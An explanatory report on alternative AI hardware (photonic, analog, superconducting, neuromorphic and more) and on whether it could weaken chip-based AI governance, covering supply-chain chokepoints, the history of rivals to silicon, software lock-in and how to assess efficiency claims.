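# Alternative computing hardware and the governance of AI chips

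## What does AI chip governance rely on, and what would count as an alternative?

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence by controlling, tracking or measuring the computing hardware it runs on. In the best-known example, the United States in October 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted exports of the machines and software for making them. Such a policy depends on the fact that practically all large models now run on digital processors made in CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly every digital chip, and that very few firms can make the best of these processors.

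Alternative hardware performs AI computations by other means, such as light, analog currents, superconducting circuits, living cells or quantum states. Whether it could weaken chip-based governance depends on what manufacturing the new devices require, what they do well and how governments have worded their rules.

### What an AI chip does

An accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. The main kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell, and the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designs. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights, in large tables, called matrices. To process an input, the chip turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Each number in the result is the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight,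 and so on along the row. One multiplication followed by one addition is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, which engineers usually count as two operations. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes about 16.8 million MACs. A language model that uses all of its 70 billion weights needs roughly 70 billion MACs to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

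Most of these MACs are independent of one another, so a chip can do thousands at once. Jouppi (2025) explains in *Architectures for the AI Era* that Google's TPUs use a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units. Numbers pass from each unit to its neighbour, and once the chip has fetched data from memory, it reuses that data more than 100 times.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

That reuse saves energy because fetching a number takes far more energy than multiplying it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives representative figures for older, 45-nanometre chips: fetching 64 bits from DRAM, the main memory on separate chips, takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation takes a few picojoules. Better transistors have not closed the gap. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports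 that the step from 45 to 7 nanometres cut the energy of a 32-bit operation from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while an access to conventional DRAM stayed near 1,300. Bringing the memory closer did help. In its summary of *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* by Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), the chip-design software company Cadence reports a 6.3-fold improvement in DRAM access over the same span and credits it to packaging.

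How much this matters depends on the workload. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy of a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules and that of fetching one bit from DRAM at about 5. On those figures, a 16-bit weight takes 80 picojoules to fetch and 0.3 to use in one multiply-accumulate (MAC). If the chip uses the weight once, arithmetic accounts for less than half a percent of the energy. If it uses the weight 1,000 times, the fetch energy falls to 0.08 picojoules per MAC and arithmetic accounts for about four-fifths of the total, leaving out the energy of moving numbers within the chip. This partly explains why *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022) argues that computation often consumes more energy than memory in modern accelerators, since the main reason it gives is heavy reuse.

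Either arithmetic or memory can limit how fast a language model runs. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference, the running of a finished model, into two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, much as in training, and the speed of arithmetic is often the limit. In decode, it produces one token at a time and must read the weights again for each, so the speed of memory is the limit. A 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight occupies 140 gigabytes. An accelerator with eight stacks of the newest memory, at 2,048 gigabytes per second each, could read those weights about 117 times a second, so a single user could get no more than about that many tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic units are. When the chip serves many users together, they can share each reading of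 the weights, but each user still needs a separate key-value cache, the store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Patel and Singh calculate that for one model of this size, the cache reaches 43 gigabytes at a length of 128,000 tokens.

### Memory, fabs and the firms that control them

The industry addresses the decode problem with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of up to 16 DRAM chips that sits beside the accelerator and sends it data through more than a thousand parallel connections. A first-generation stack from 2013 delivered 128 gigabytes per second, a sixteenth of what today's stacks deliver. The stacks are hard to make and getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson find that the price per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary DRAM became cheaper over a similar period before a general price surge in 2026.

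The processor comes from a leading-edge fab, a factory that makes the densest current generation of transistors. Packing transistors more densely fits more arithmetic units on a chip and generally reduces the energy each operation uses. These fabs print the finest features with extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), whose light source and machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Memory makers need EUV too. SK hynix, a South Korean producer of HBM, plans to buy around $8 billion of EUV equipment by the end of 2027 (Garg, 2026, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*).

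A chokepoint is a step in the chip supply chain that a government can block because so few firms can perform it. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of advanced-node fabrication. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all HBM. Nvidia dominates accelerator design, and Patel and Singh cite a forecast that it will hold 70–75% of the accelerator market through the decade.

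Supply has been tighter at some of these steps than at others. The four largest American designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was in short supply in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has been since then and probably will be through 2027. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs. The market for ordinary DRAM is less exclusive, and China's CXMT had 9% of it by revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). An analyst in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) treats CXMT's possible expansion into HBM as an open question.

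### Why governments can govern compute

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) and is based on four properties of compute. Compute is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs a large building and draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their operations per second. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated.

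Data and algorithms do worse on the first two counts because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control it. Compute can also be hard to monitor. An operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a building does not show whether the machines inside train AI or host websites.

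Governments and researchers have derived a range of tools from these properties. Some are in force and others remain proposals:

- Export controls: a government forbids or licenses foreign sales of chips and of the equipment for making them.
- Chip registry: an authority records who owns each AI chip and where it is.
- Compute reporting: developers and cloud companies declare training runs above a set number of operations.
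- Customer checks: cloud companies verify who is renting large amounts of computing power.
- Workload monitoring: operators show what kind of work their chips did without exposing the data.
- Attestation: a chip gives cryptographically signed proof of what it is and what software it runs.
- Networking limits: chipmakers restrict the links between chips so that buyers cannot build large clusters.
- Remote enforcement: a chip slows down or stops when its digital licence expires.
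- Multiparty control: a large training run starts only after several parties have signed for it.
- Conditional cloud access: cloud companies cut off customers who break safety rules.
- Allocation: governments fund or steer computing power towards chosen users and purposes.

Reporting requirements for AI models depend on a common unit of computation. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That threshold relied on everyone's hardware performing operations that a regulator could count and compare.

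### What counts as an alternative

Chips that compete with Nvidia's are not necessarily alternatives for the purposes of governance. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are digital CMOS processors, and so are the chips from Cerebras and Groq, whose unusual designs tried to keep whole models in fast on-chip memory. All four are made in much the same factories as Nvidia's chips, and a regulator can measure them in much the same way.

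Alternative hardware differs from the GPU in at least one of three ways. It may change the physical carrier of information from ordinary electric charge to light, superconducting current, qubits (the units of quantum computing) or cells. It may represent numbers with a continuous quantity, a train of pulses or a probability instead of a string of bits. Or it may change the architecture, most often by doing arithmetic inside the memory so that a model's weights don't have to be moved. Many devices combine these changes, such as photonic processors, which usually replace both the carrier and the bits.

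| Technology | What it changes | How it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Carrier, usually representation | Optical elements scale beams of light to multiply; detectors add up the results |
| Analog in-memory | Representation and architecture | Memory cells act as adjustable resistors; currents through them multiply and add |
| Digital in-memory | Architecture | Small digital processors work beside the memory cells on the same chip |
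| Neuromorphic | Representation and architecture | Units modelled on neurons exchange brief pulses, usually only when something changes |
| Living neurons | Carrier and representation | Electrodes stimulate cultured nerve cells and record their response |
| DNA | Carrier and representation | Strands that encode data bind to and displace one another in solution |
| Superconducting | Carrier | Very cold circuits switch tiny pulses of current that meet no resistance |
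| Reversible | Architecture | Logic circuits that can run backwards recover energy that others lose as heat |
| Probabilistic | Representation | Circuits that fluctuate between 0 and 1 draw random samples directly |
| Quantum | Carrier and representation | Operations on qubits make the paths to wrong answers cancel out |

The line between conventional and alternative hardware is unclear, especially for designs that bring memory and processor closer together. Ma and Patterson use "processing-in-memory" only for designs with both on one piece of silicon, and "processing-near-memory" for those with the two close together on separate pieces. A processing-near-memory design is an ordinary digital processor with a shorter path to its data. Many neuromorphic chips also consist of standard CMOS transistors in an unusual arrangement, so computing in a new way does not necessarily require a different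 kind of factory.

An alternative also doesn't have to replace the whole machine. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) describes an ideal system of digital cores close to stacked memory, with optical links between distant parts and quantum computing for selected tasks. Using light to carry data between GPUs is different from using it to do the multiplication.

### Three ways an alternative could matter

A new technology could matter for chip governance because it avoids a chokepoint, lowers the cost of AI, or falls outside the wording of a rule.

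A country or company avoids a chokepoint if it can build useful AI hardware without a step that others can block. This test has to cover the complete system. A processor made without EUV in an older fab would still depend on SK hynix, Samsung or Micron if it read its weights from HBM, and on advanced packaging if it sat beside that memory. Memory has been in the shortest supply, so a device that replaces only the chips that do the arithmetic may leave the hardest constraint in place.

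Lower costs could affect governance even if TSMC made all the new chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute governance works better when a given level of capability takes a lot of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Cheap, energy-efficient hardware would weaken the last two conditions and put today's capabilities within reach of more people. It would not necessarily change who leads, because the biggest buyers could use the same hardware to train larger models. The saving also depends on which operations the technology improves. On the figures above, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would cut the energy of single-user decode by less than half a percent, while eliminating the need to fetch weights from DRAM would remove nearly all of it.

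A device falls outside a rule when the rule's legal definition doesn't fit it. American export rules score AI chips partly by operations per second and the length of the numbers they handle, but some analog or quantum devices have no obvious value for either. An exporter could lawfully ship such a device even if it were expensive and depended on every supply-chain chokepoint. A government can close this gap by amending the rule, if it notices in time. It has no comparable remedy when a rival makes a chip at home from its own supplies, even if the rule's definition covers that chip.

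## Why did earlier rivals of digital silicon lose, and what ties AI to GPUs?

Engineers have been trying to replace silicon logic, and to build special machines for AI, since around 1960. Many of these projects produced working hardware. Their technical faults differed, but most had the same problem: ordinary silicon chips kept improving while the rival was in development. Alternative hardware faces this problem today, because it has to compete with the GPUs on sale when it is ready.

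### IBM's superconducting computer

At very low temperatures some metals carry electric current without resistance. In the late 1950s several American companies used this effect in a switch called the cryotron, in which a small current in one wire stops the resistance-free current in another. Mody (2016), a historian of technology, describes a 100-person cryotron programme at IBM with money from the National Security Agency (NSA). By 1961 General Electric had a working memory circuit at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the time. Within about a year, General Electric and most of its competitors gave up on cryotrons, because silicon integrated circuits worked at room temperature and looked much easier to mass-produce.

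IBM then tried a faster switch, the Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by an insulating layer so thin that pairs of electrons can tunnel through it. By 1967 the IBM researcher Juri Matisoo had made a junction that switched in less than a billionth of a second. The NSA, which hoped for a computer fast enough to break Soviet codes, agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the programme's cost. At its peak in the early 1980s the programme employed around 125 people and cost about $20 million a year. Mody puts the total cost at roughly $250 million in 2016 dollars.

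In 1980 the physicist Emerson Pugh led a study for IBM's management of how Josephson technology would compare with silicon over the following 15 years. The study estimated that a Josephson chip might someday run three to six times as fast as a silicon chip of the same power. It also found that silicon engineers had shrunk their circuits with far less trouble from heat than anyone had hoped when the Josephson programme began. One senior colleague wrote that a threefold advantage at most was too small to justify the programme, given the technical uncertainties. Twelve of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel it.

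IBM instead appointed a new manager and gave him two years. A second study was then clearly unfavourable to Josephson circuits. Some gates failed to reset at the end of a clock cycle, and preventing this would have made the chips slower. The memory cells also looked hard to shrink much further. IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983. A 1986 Physics Today article listed the devices' shrinking advantage over silicon as the first of IBM's two main reasons. But Mody found that veterans of the programme still disagree about whether silicon's progress, the reset fault or the memory problem was decisive. The Japanese government funded its own Josephson project from 1981 to 1989 and reached the same conclusion.

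### Gallium arsenide and the Cray-3

Electrons move faster through gallium arsenide than through silicon, so transistors made from it can switch faster. Seymour Cray, the best-known supercomputer designer of his time, chose it for all the logic in his Cray-3. His employer, Cray Research, preferred another design and in 1989 spun the project off as Cray Computer Corporation. Gallium arsenide was unproven, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Cray-3 CPU section*, Cray had to invest in the company that made his chips.

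The encyclopedia article *Cray 3* reports that the launch customer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cancelled its order in 1991. Cray Computer Corporation lent a four-processor machine to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in 1993, and NCAR's *CCC Cray-3* lists a clock speed of about 0.5 gigahertz and a power draw of 90 kilowatts. By then government funding for supercomputers had fallen with the end of the Cold War, and buyers could also choose machines that combined many cheap silicon microprocessors. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Cray eventually got the machine working but there were no buyers. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in March 1995. Its accounts from later that year show cumulative revenue of $17.2 million, less than the list price of about $30 million for one Cray-3.

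### Optical processors, analog neural chips and Lisp machines

In January 1990 a team at AT&T's Bell Laboratories under Alan Huang demonstrated a digital processor that computed with light. Its switches were small semiconductor devices that absorbed more or less of one light beam depending on another. The processor ran at about 1 million cycles per second, while Intel had introduced a microprocessor running at 25 million the year before. Optical logic is also difficult because light beams hardly affect each other in empty space and do so only weakly inside a material. A logic gate also has to restore a faded signal to full strength and drive several further gates, which transistors do easily. Bell Labs never turned the processor into a product. Most of today's optical chips avoid the difficulties of optical logic by using light only for multiplication and leaving logic to electronics.

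Analog neural hardware is even older. In the 1960s Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff built a small neural network whose weights were electrochemical cells with adjustable resistance. The Memistor Corporation briefly sold the cells, but nobody could make them with the methods used for integrated circuits, so they did not get smaller and cheaper as transistors did.

Intel's 1989 ETANN chip solved that manufacturing problem. It stored 10,240 weights as electric charge in ordinary memory transistors and could do about 2 billion multiply-accumulates per second, far more than a microprocessor of the time. But its weights had low precision, and users had to correct for each chip's errors during training. Its main users were research groups, such as particle physicists who needed very fast decisions. Intel's next neural-network chip, the Ni1000, was digital. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames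 the failure of similar chips from the 1990s on the cost of producing each new version in custom silicon, with no consumer market to pay for it.

Other companies built computers for the symbolic AI of the 1980s, which applied logical rules to stored facts. Symbolics and its competitors sold machines designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. By the late 1980s cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent about $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on parallel computers for logic programming. These also had to compete with fast-improving ordinary processors. In addition, symbolic AI lost ground to neural networks, for which the project's machines were poorly suited.

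### A moving target

The effect of the incumbent's progress can be written as a formula. Let A be the rival's advantage when development starts, for example ten times the performance per dollar. Let g be the factor by which the incumbent improves each year and T the number of years until the rival is on sale. By then the incumbent has improved by g multiplied by itself T times, so the remaining advantage is:

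A / g<sup>T</sup>

If a rival starts with a tenfold advantage (A = 10) and the incumbent improves by a factor of 1.4 a year (g = 1.4) for five years (T = 5), the incumbent becomes 5.4 times better and the rival's advantage shrinks to about 1.9-fold. A rate of 1.4 is realistic for energy efficiency. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had historically doubled about every two years.

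A newer estimate for cost is less favourable to the rival. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate (g = 1.49), a tenfold advantage shrinks to about 1.4-fold after five years and disappears after 5.8. The rival would need a 73-fold advantage at the start to be ten times better when it arrives five years later. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year, which would reduce the tenfold advantage to between 2.1 and 0.8 times the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold by then.

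The outcome depends heavily on what the rival is better at. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast Nvidia's best datacentre GPUs improved from 2007 to 2025, using the peak figures on specification sheets. The table applies the formula to the paper's rates and to the two above.

| Measure | Yearly improvement | What remains of a tenfold advantage after 5 years | Source of the rate |
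|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second, per GPU | 68.7% | 0.7 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 16-bit operations per second, per watt | 55.4% | 1.1 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Performance per dollar of chips bought | 49% | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 40% | 1.9 | Rahman |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 29.6% | 2.7 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth per watt | 19.4% | 4.1 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
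| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 7.6 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

A device that only does arithmetic more efficiently therefore competes where GPUs improve fastest. A device that reduces the need to fetch weights from memory has much more time to reach the market, and memory is also the bottleneck in single-user text generation.

The formula is a rough guide because it treats the rival's design as fixed. If its developers improve it by a factor h each year, the remaining advantage is A × (h / g)<sup>T</sup>, which grows over time if h exceeds g. GPU progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. A start-up comparing itself with the GPUs of early 2024 would therefore have overestimated its lead. Finally, g may fall, because part of the long-run growth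 in 16-bit performance came from new circuits that Nvidia could introduce only once.

### The hardware lottery

Falling behind on speed or cost is only part of the difficulty for alternative hardware. Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are as good or better.

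Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but deep networks took roughly three more decades to gain wide acceptance. The processors of the time handled instructions largely one after another and fetched data through a narrow channel, which made large matrix multiplications very slow. GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, could do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

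The transformer, the design behind today's language models, fits GPUs especially well. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a special case of a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points. In a transformer, every token is connected to every other, so a GPU can process all the connections as dense matrix multiplications. Graph networks with fewer connections need fewer calculations in principle, but they are orders of magnitude slower to train on current hardware. Hooker gives a similar example from computer vision, where capsule networks, designed to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs.

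Once an idea becomes dominant, manufacturers adapt their chips to it. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017. The first Tensor Cores multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices in one step, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates. Later versions handled progressively shorter numbers, down to 4 bits in 2024, and halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that this specialisation has hurt other users, because performance on the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations need peaked in 2022 and has since declined in Nvidia's top GPUs. The move to 4 bits also matters for analog hardware, because its designers could once offer energy savings in exchange for lower precision, and GPU users can now make much the same trade.

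### CUDA, compilers and the cost of switching

Software strengthens AI's tie to GPUs. AI researchers usually write programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made routines for each operation. On Nvidia's chips, those routines use CUDA, the company's programming platform, and libraries that its engineers have spent many years tuning for neural networks. A new chip needs its own routines, or a compiler that translates each program into instructions the chip can run efficiently.

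In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works in practice. They tested more than 60 functions from each of three frameworks, including the most-used ones and random samples from the rest, on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU. Of the PyTorch functions, 44% failed partly or completely on the TPU. Among those that ran on both, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Popular functions fared no better than obscure ones. JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, did much better. Only 3% of its functions failed on the TPU, and 91.8% ran faster there than on the GPU.

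These results show that switching was hard in 2023, and that a chipmaker can solve the problem by developing the framework and the chip together. Switching is probably easier today than the results suggest. Mince and colleagues used PyTorch 1.12 and a TPU from 2018, both of which have had several successors. They also tested individual functions, some of which took less than a millisecond on the GPU, so fixed overhead such as compiling the code may explain part of the slowdown. A company that runs one large model on thousands of chips can afford to rewrite the few operations that matter most.

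### How strong is the hardware-lottery thesis?

A slow or failed function shows that an idea is hard to try on certain hardware. It does not show that the idea would have won on better hardware, which Hooker acknowledges is hard to establish. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) accepts a more limited version of the thesis, that GPUs influenced which designs became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, but argues that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better than the transformer. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* gives a reason to think little has been lost, since large transformers can learn from data some of the structure built into graph networks.

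*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), however, warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it one token at a time. The example is weak because most text diffusion models are themselves transformers and run on GPUs.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware design, and recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chips before these are widely available. There is some precedent. Researchers had found that they could remove many of a network's weights with little loss, but GPUs could not take advantage of the gaps. In 2020 Nvidia added support for matrices in which at least two of every four numbers are zero. However, that change helped existing neural networks run faster on an existing kind of chip. Hooker estimates that a new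 chip costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if it is used for more than three years, so few companies will build one for an algorithm that nobody uses yet.

### Challengers that won

GPUs were once challengers too. In the 2000s AI researchers ran their programs on general-purpose processors, which had long become faster as transistors shrank. Hooker argues that this progress had made specialised chips a bad investment, because the next general-purpose processor would soon catch up. When the progress slowed, specialised chips could keep their advantage for longer. In the formula, the incumbent's g fell while the GPU's rate of improvement stayed high. Video-game players had also paid for much of the GPU's development, so AI researchers could buy a chip that already existed.

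Google's TPU succeeded by a different route. Google designed and deployed the first version in about 15 months and had it running in its data centres in 2015. At g = 1.4, a tenfold advantage would shrink only to 6.6-fold in that time. Google was also its own customer and wrote its own compiler, so it did not have to persuade outside programmers to leave CUDA. By Epoch AI's figures, the TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. This comparison is biased towards the TPU because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit. Google has recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers.

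Both successes involved digital CMOS chips made in the same kinds of factories as the incumbent's. They are good evidence that a new architecture can succeed, but they provide little evidence about whether a new physical technology can, since its developers would have to build up manufacturing, memory and software at the same time.

### What became of the digital start-ups

Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras show how hard it has been to compete with Nvidia even without that extra burden. All three design digital chips that keep much more data in fast on-chip memory than a GPU does.

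Graphcore, a British company, raised about $700 million and was valued at $2.8 billion in 2020. It sold its processors as an alternative to GPUs for both training and running models, but customers had to move their programs to its software to use them. Its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million, and the Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for around $600 million, less than investors had put in. It has continued as a SoftBank subsidiary.

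Groq and Cerebras had more success after they focused on inference and began selling access to models over the internet. A customer who sends a prompt and gets an answer back never deals with the chip's compiler, so CUDA matters much less. The companies' main selling point was speed for individual users, whom GPUs serve more slowly because they have to wait for data from memory.

In December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had earlier helped create the TPU. Groq remained a separate company in name, but in March 2026 Nvidia presented a Groq-based inference chip to work alongside its GPUs. Cerebras stayed independent. In January 2026 it announced a contract worth more than $10 billion to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028, and a funding round the following month valued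 it at $23 billion.

Neither company has come close to displacing the GPU. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's chips accounted for about 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracks, although its data leave out Groq and Cerebras and count Google's and Amazon's chips at cost. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the performance gap with Nvidia without seriously affecting its dominance. Developers of analog or photonic chips could probably get around software lock-in most easily by selling inference as a service, but they would still have to run a large model accurately on their hardware.

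## How should claims of speed and energy savings be judged?

Developers of alternative hardware often report that a device is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than a GPU. That figure can be accurate for the part they measured, but a data centre that installed the device might save very little if the measurement left out components the device needs, or if the device takes over only a small part of the work.

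### Core, chip, server and data centre

Engineers usually express efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. A device that achieves 1 TOPS/W uses one picojoule per operation. The figure depends heavily on which components engineers include in the measurement.

| Boundary | What it includes | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The optical elements, memory cells or circuits that multiply and add | Converters, lasers, data storage, control circuits |
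| Chip | The core, its converters, on-chip memory and control circuits | Separate lasers, HBM or other DRAM, the host processor |
| Server | Chips, main memory, fans and the host processor, an ordinary CPU that prepares data and issues commands | Network, separate storage, the building's cooling |
| Data centre | All of the above, plus network, storage, cooling and losses in the power supply | Nothing on the site |

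Estimates of energy use can depend heavily on what is counted. In *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) assume that a laser mounted on a silicon chip turns about 9% of its electricity into light. A developer who counts only the energy of the light would therefore understate the laser's electricity use by a factor of about 11.

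### The cost of converting signals

Most photonic and analog devices have to exchange data with digital memory. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input number into a voltage, which may then control a beam of light. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each result back into a number. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, estimate the power of a converter as:

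P = E × 2<sup>b</sup> × f

Here b is the number of bits, f is the number of conversions per second, and E is the energy per conversion step. An 8-bit converter distinguishes 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, steps. Each extra bit doubles the power, so going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 16.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put E at about 15 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) for both kinds of converter at a billion conversions per second. An 8-bit conversion then takes about 3.8 picojoules. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) gives 17 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate (MAC) as a low value for optical computing, so one conversion takes more than 200 times as much energy as a MAC at that value.

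A device can spread this cost over many MACs. An array with N inputs and N outputs performs N × N MACs but needs only N conversions in each direction, so the converters' energy per MAC is:

(E<sub>DAC</sub> + E<sub>ADC</sub>) / N

where each term is now the energy of a whole conversion. With the figures above, the converters use 0.96 picojoules per MAC in an 8-by-8 array, 0.24 in a 32-by-32 array and 0.08 in a 100-by-100 array. A digital chip uses about 0.3 picojoules for a 16-bit MAC, on the estimate given earlier in this report, and less for an 8-bit one. A small analog array can therefore lose its whole advantage to its converters, even if the multiplication itself costs nothing.

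Optical devices also need an amplifier between each light detector and its ADC. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that each amplifier draws 30 milliwatts, about four times the power of the two converters together at a billion results per second. Running the device faster spreads the amplifier's power over more results but makes the ADC less efficient. The components in *Green Light* (2026), a simulation of photonic chips for transformers, include an ADC that draws 2.55 milliwatts at a billion conversions per second and another that draws 30 milliwatts, almost twelve times as much, at ten billion.

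### What the rest of the system does to the gain

Suppose a system uses 100 units of energy, 40 of them for matrix multiplication. If new hardware cuts the energy used for multiplication by a factor of 100, those 40 units become 0.4. The other 60 don't change, so the total is 60.4, and the system's energy use has fallen by a factor of only 1.66. Even if multiplication used no energy at all, the factor would be only 1.67.

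In general, if f is the share of the energy that the new hardware takes over and s is the factor by which it reduces that share, the overall improvement is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

This is the energy version of Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much faster a program becomes when they speed up one part of it.

| Share of energy taken over | Overall gain if that share becomes 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
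|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

If a device cuts the energy used for multiplication a hundredfold, the whole system becomes ten times more efficient only if multiplication originally took about 91% of the energy. Below that share, having the device take over more of the system's work usually helps more than making the device more efficient.

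The new hardware may also use extra energy. If its converters and lasers use 10 units in the 40% example, the total rises to 70.4 and the gain falls to 1.42.

The share of energy used for arithmetic varies greatly with the workload. It is less than half a percent when a language model serves a single user, but about four-fifths when the chip uses each weight 1,000 times. In the second case, cutting the energy of arithmetic a hundredfold could make the system nearly five times as efficient, ignoring the energy used to move data within the chip. A device that also removes the need to fetch weights replaces operations that use a larger share of the energy in both cases.

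### Questions to ask about any claim

A buyer or regulator can learn a lot about a reported advantage by asking how the developers made the comparison:

- What number precision did each side use? Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, describe a test in which IBM's NorthPole chip ran a language model with 4-bit intermediate values while the GPUs used 16-bit ones. Some of NorthPole's advantage may have come from the shorter numbers.
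- How accurate were the answers? A device that makes more errors than a large digital model should face a smaller digital model that makes equally many.
- How large was the model? A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights fills 1,681 arrays of 100 by 100. A device with fewer arrays has to keep reloading them, which takes time and energy.
- What was the batch size, meaning the number of inputs processed together? A GPU that handles one small input at a time leaves most of its arithmetic units idle.
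- How old was the GPU? At the 55% yearly growth in 16-bit performance per watt that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a GPU that is three years out of date makes a rival look 3.7 times better than a current one would.
- Did the developers measure the result or simulate it? A simulation may omit manufacturing faults and the work of keeping analog parts calibrated.
- Does the claim concern inference or training? Training changes the weights again and again, and Zhu and colleagues note that some memory materials in photonic chips wear out with repeated writing.

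### What MLPerf and NeuroBench measure

Standard benchmarks settle several of these questions in advance. MLPerf is a set of industry tests in which companies run the same AI models on their own systems and must reach set accuracy targets. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tests measure energy. For inference on servers, an approved meter records the whole system's electricity use for at least 60 seconds, and the result is given as inputs processed per joule.

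Under this method, companies cannot report the accelerator's power alone, because processors, memory and network are in use at different stages of the work. They also cannot substitute the chip's thermal design power, the heat that its cooling must be able to remove, which is often much higher than the power the chip uses. The measurement omits separate storage, data preparation and building-level cooling. For large training clusters, companies rely on the machines' own sensors and may estimate the power of network switches.

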